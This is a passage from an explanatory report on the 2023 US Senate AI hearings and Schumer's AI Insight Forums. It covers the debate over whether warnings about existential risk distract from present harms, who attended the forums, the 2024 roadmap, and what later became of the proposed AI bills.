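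Although this hearing had the most talk of catastrophe, none of the four senators who asked questions in the first round asked about extinction in that round. Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and what would happen if Google built Anthropic's model into its search engine. Klobuchar asked about fake videos of politicians and scams that imitate a grandchild's voice, and Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. In the second round, Hawley asked about the supply of chips from Taiwan. He then turned to a present harm that the earlier hearing had missed, citing a Wall Street Journal report that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, on average, screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT.

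People who already worried about catastrophe welcomed the July session. The Center for AI Policy, in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), commended the "substantive discussion of existential risks" and noted that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people write about such risks, the post *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* expressed surprise at how much of the hearing dealt with them. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, listed discrimination and disinformation alongside catastrophe as reasons to regulate. By contrast, Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described his questions as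 being about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs.

The critics have a stronger case when it comes to the choice of witnesses. Amodei, Bengio and Russell all mentioned discrimination or bias in their opening statements, but none of them testified as a specialist in it. Oremus had made the same complaint about the May panel, and the senators did not address it in July.

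### Can the same rules deal with both?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to the Nature editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. Senators don't have to choose between addressing the two kinds of risk if one rule reduces both.

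Some proposals covered both present and catastrophic harms. At the July hearing, Russell wanted regulators to remove a system from the market if it broke certain rules, "from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons". Amodei described testing and auditing as scaffolding. An agency that had learned to test models for misinformation could add tests for biological knowledge and later for the ability to copy themselves. Hawley's proposed right to sue would likewise have covered people harmed by false medical advice and victims of much worse harms.

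Hartzog's complaint in September about half measures weakens this reply, because an inadequate audit does little good even if it covers both kinds of danger. He also counted transparency, ethical principles and efforts to reduce bias as half measures, since even an unbiased system can help powerful organisations manipulate and dominate people. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, West objected that audits leave under-resourced outsiders to police companies worth billions, which she called "a fairly weak foundation".

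Some remedies address only one kind of harm. A ban on predictive policing would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and a licensing requirement for the largest models would not cover a small program that screens job applicants unfairly. Lawmakers who want to address both kinds of harm need to pass separate measures, so the limits on their time matter here too.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety techniques to hold off regulators. A company can present its own evaluations as a reason to rely on voluntary standards that industry controls, or use privacy techniques such as synthetic data to argue that a data law does not apply to it. Their argument supports the critics' suspicion that a company can promote safety and resist oversight at the same time. But it does not show that fear of catastrophe is to blame,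 since much of the language they examine is about privacy and fairness, which critics of the hearings wanted to put first.

### Evidence of a trade-off

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, broke the distraction argument into premises and tested each one. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy discussions dominated by executives, corporate messages about the future, and legislation aimed at future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

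They find the causal claims weakest. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives dominated policy discussions in other industries long before anyone worried about AI. On legislation, they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but allow that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

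Their examples show that politicians can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more those politicians would have done without that talk. Finding that out requires comparing people who have heard the warnings with people who haven't.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this question with members of the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one topic (AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits), while a control group read none. Participants then rated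 what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk increased concern about it, raising ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. In every group in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

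One result, from the second experiment, hinted at distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably treat the evidence for distraction as inconsistent.

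These experiments measured public opinion, not the attention of legislators. A person filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, but a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend the same afternoon on facial recognition. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of warnings from famous scientists and chief executives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Researchers would have to compare how congressional committees and their staff divided their time before and after the warnings of 2023 to settle the question for Congress.

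## How did the hearings relate to Schumer's AI Insight Forums, and what came of both?

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate majority leader in 2023, was working on AI before Altman testified. According to the timeline in Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), he signalled his plan to lead AI legislation on 13 April 2023 and discussed regulation with Elon Musk on 26 April, almost three weeks before the first hearing. On 21 June he presented his SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability (letting users learn why a system gave a particular answer). He ranked innovation above all four and called it the "north star".

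In the same June speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he announced the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators and invited experts. He said the forums "can't and won't replace" work already under way in Congress, and that committees would go on holding hearings and developing policy. He complained that hearings alone were too slow, with each senator asking questions for five minutes on a different issue. VentureBeat described the forums as taking the place of hearings, and Schumer did say in July that he wanted the experts to talk while senators "just listen", but the June speech doesn't support that description.

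There is little evidence that the May hearing caused the forums. Schumer had started his effort before it, and his speech did not mention Altman's testimony, although he named Blumenthal, Hawley and Blackburn among the senators he wanted to join him. In a year-end review, Axios (2023) traced much of the conversation about regulation to Altman's request for it, which may be right about the mood in Washington but doesn't show that Schumer changed his plans.

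The hearings' influence is easier to see in what the forum guests discussed. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that guests at the first forum argued over a new agency and over licences, which IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that a liability specialist's written statement for the sixth forum cited a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal that would deny Section 230 protection to generative AI. Two guests at the seventh forum, Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance and Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters, later testified at the subcommittee's journalism hearing in January 2024.

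### How the forums worked

The first forum, on 13 September, ran for about six hours and drew more than 60 senators. Each guest had three minutes to speak, and then Schumer and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, led a discussion. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. The forum was closed to the press and the public. Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and that everyone had raised a hand.

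The picture of silent senators fits the first forum but not the whole series. Later forums were shorter and looser. At the third and fourth, experts answered attendees' questions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. Mike Capps, who ran the software company Howso, attended the seventh and was surprised by how strong the senators' questions were. He told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, that about 80 congressional staff took notes.

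Schumer, Rounds, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Todd Young of Indiana, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, hosted the forums. Their official guest lists show who from the 2023 hearings returned for the forums.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests listed | Hearing witnesses, and other guests from their companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 31 | Altman, Smith; Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic, NVIDIA |
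| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | None |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Microsoft |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | None |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Microsoft |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | None |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | None |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | Bengio, Russell; OpenAI, Anthropic |
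| 6 December | National security | 21 | Microsoft |

All five companies that had testified sent someone to the forums, and four of the nine witnesses attended in person. Marcus and Hartzog, the two witnesses most sceptical of the industry, are not on any of the attendee lists.

Friends of the Earth calculated that 41% of the guests across all nine forums had ties to the technology industry. It drew on Miller's tracker, which shows the same proportion for the first six: 44 of 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Miller counted unions as part of civil society. They supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, and one more at each of the last two. (Miller counted 22 guests at the first forum, fewer than the official list, which seems to include colleagues who came with them.)

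Industry was the largest group at the forums but not a majority, whereas company employees made up five of the nine witnesses at the 2023 hearings. But about 60% of the guests at the first forum, which had by far the largest audience of senators, were well-known figures from technology companies. The session on national security had 21 guests, of whom only two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union.

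### The argument over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, did not object to hearing from executives. She told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that if billionaires wanted to lobby for rules protecting their "near-monopolies", they could do it in public. She said the Senate already had a suitable setting in its hearings, where witnesses sometimes take an oath and senators can ask tough questions.

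Hawley called the first forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). He refused to attend and talked to reporters outside. Blackburn thanked Schumer for organising the event but said Congress had "always conducted its business in the sunshine" (Washington Examiner, 2023, *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation*). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had written to Schumer in June to object to private briefings that preceded the forums. It wanted the Senate to record and publish any risks it had identified.

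The guest list drew as much criticism as the closed doors. The Daily Beast counted 13 technology chief executives among 22 guests, but the official list has only nine people who were running technology companies at the time. The article seems to have included former chiefs such as Bill Gates of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google. Nine is still a lot in a room with one academic researcher, Deborah Raji of Berkeley. She told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be".

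Schumer replied that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation and that such a technical subject required experts. Young called the criticism "unhelpful" and asked Warren and Hawley whom they would add. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and disagreed. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who often criticises corporations, saw nothing wrong with "having a dialogue and listening". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, thought senators should hear from everybody and could then make up their own minds. Blumenthal said he would learn from any source willing to help. He had met Microsoft's Brad Smith before the September hearing, and said testimony from witnesses like Smith had informed the framework he wrote with Hawley.

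Most of these replies don't address Warren's point, because they defend talking to executives, which she had accepted. Only Schumer's argument about candour addresses it, and Capps gave that argument some support when he said that nobody at his session was trying to get a partisan moment on television. But what executives told reporters after the first forum was not especially candid, though they may have made franker remarks that nobody repeated. Confino found that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, praised open source two months after Meta had released a free model.

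### Hearings and forums compared

Altman gave his "no equity" answer at a hearing, under oath and on the public record, so Musk's lawyer could use it against him in court three years later. The first forum had no oath and no public transcript. The working group later linked to guests' written statements, but those don't show how anyone responded when challenged. A senator at a hearing can also press a witness in public, as Ossoff did in May.

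The forums had a much better range of guests than the hearings. No union leader or civil rights advocate testified at the three hearings in 2023, but the forums included both. The fourth forum included Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, the group whose absence Oremus had noticed in May. But sixteen guests shared two hours at that forum, so they weren't guaranteed much time to speak. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller she had no chance to answer the financial companies' account of AI's benefits. Several people in the room said Hoan Ton-That, who ran the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time.

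Senators also took up industry's ideas in the public hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings the subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. She identified three beliefs that company witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are advancing national values. Altman, for example, hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but said current systems could not. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation. Leach uses selected quotations rather than counts, so her study shows that senators sometimes repeated the industry's claims but not how often they resisted them.

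The arguments from the hearings came up again in the forums. At the eighth, guests discussed whether alarm about AI was really an attempt at regulatory capture, and attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea. Russell noticed that the guests who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the question. Guests also raised both sides of the distraction argument. Raji stressed harms already occurring at the first forum. After the second, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told FedScoop that there had been "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks".

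### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap for Senate committees. Its most definite recommendation was to raise spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that Schmidt had chaired. He was also one of the few people invited to two forums. According to the roadmap, everyone at the second forum supported spending at that level.

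The roadmap was more tentative about rules. It supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and asked committees to write legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also asked them to consider whether to ban social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, and whether new liability standards were needed. Committees were also to work out when the law should require testing of the most capable models before release, which was the closest the roadmap came to Altman's plan of May 2023. It did not propose a licence or a new AI agency. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* welcomed that omission.

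Industry welcomed the roadmap, according to the responses collected in Miller and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. IBM's Krishna promised to help put it into practice, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was glad it did not call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". Civil rights groups were mostly dismayed. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a guest at the fifth forum, compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" only three times in its 30 pages, twice in the appendix. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, was more positive. It welcomed the support for a privacy law but regretted the lack of any plan for an expert regulator.

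On 20 May, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates, including Hartzog, released the shadow report that Friends of the Earth also published, according to EPIC (2024). The report linked to 206 pieces of evidence under eleven headings, including labour, immigration and climate change, and argued that the case for legislation had been clear before the first forum met. It was wrong to say that the roadmap "pledges" $32 billion, because four senators could only urge their colleagues to spend the money. But its complaint about the imbalance was fair, because the roadmap named a sum for research and left most of the rules for others to consider.

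Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, called the forums "a stalling tactic". The timing partly supports the charge. In September 2023 Schumer had promised legislation within months, but according to the shadow report, he had not brought an AI bill to the floor by the following May. That doesn't show he meant to delay, and he had told committees from the start to keep working. Schumer was also not the only obstacle, since Cruz objected in December 2023 when Hawley asked the Senate to pass the Section 230 bill by unanimous consent.

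### What became of the proposals

On the day the roadmap appeared, the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections. One, sponsored by Klobuchar, Hawley and others, would have banned deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates. Schumer had called elections one of his highest priorities, but Congress passed none of the three before the November election. Republicans then won the Senate, and Schumer lost control of its agenda.

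Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them. The roadmap had supported considering such a law, but Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the act, and it is hard to credit the forums with it.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework never became a single comprehensive bill, but the two senators pursued some of its aims in separate bills. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, introduced in July 2025, would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. It would make much of what Blackburn had asked Altman to promise in May 2023 legally enforceable. In September 2025, four months after Altman testified against government approval, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence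 Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a federal testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. This was the closest they had come to turning their licensing proposal into law.

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed strong AI legislation. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged after the election that such legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.
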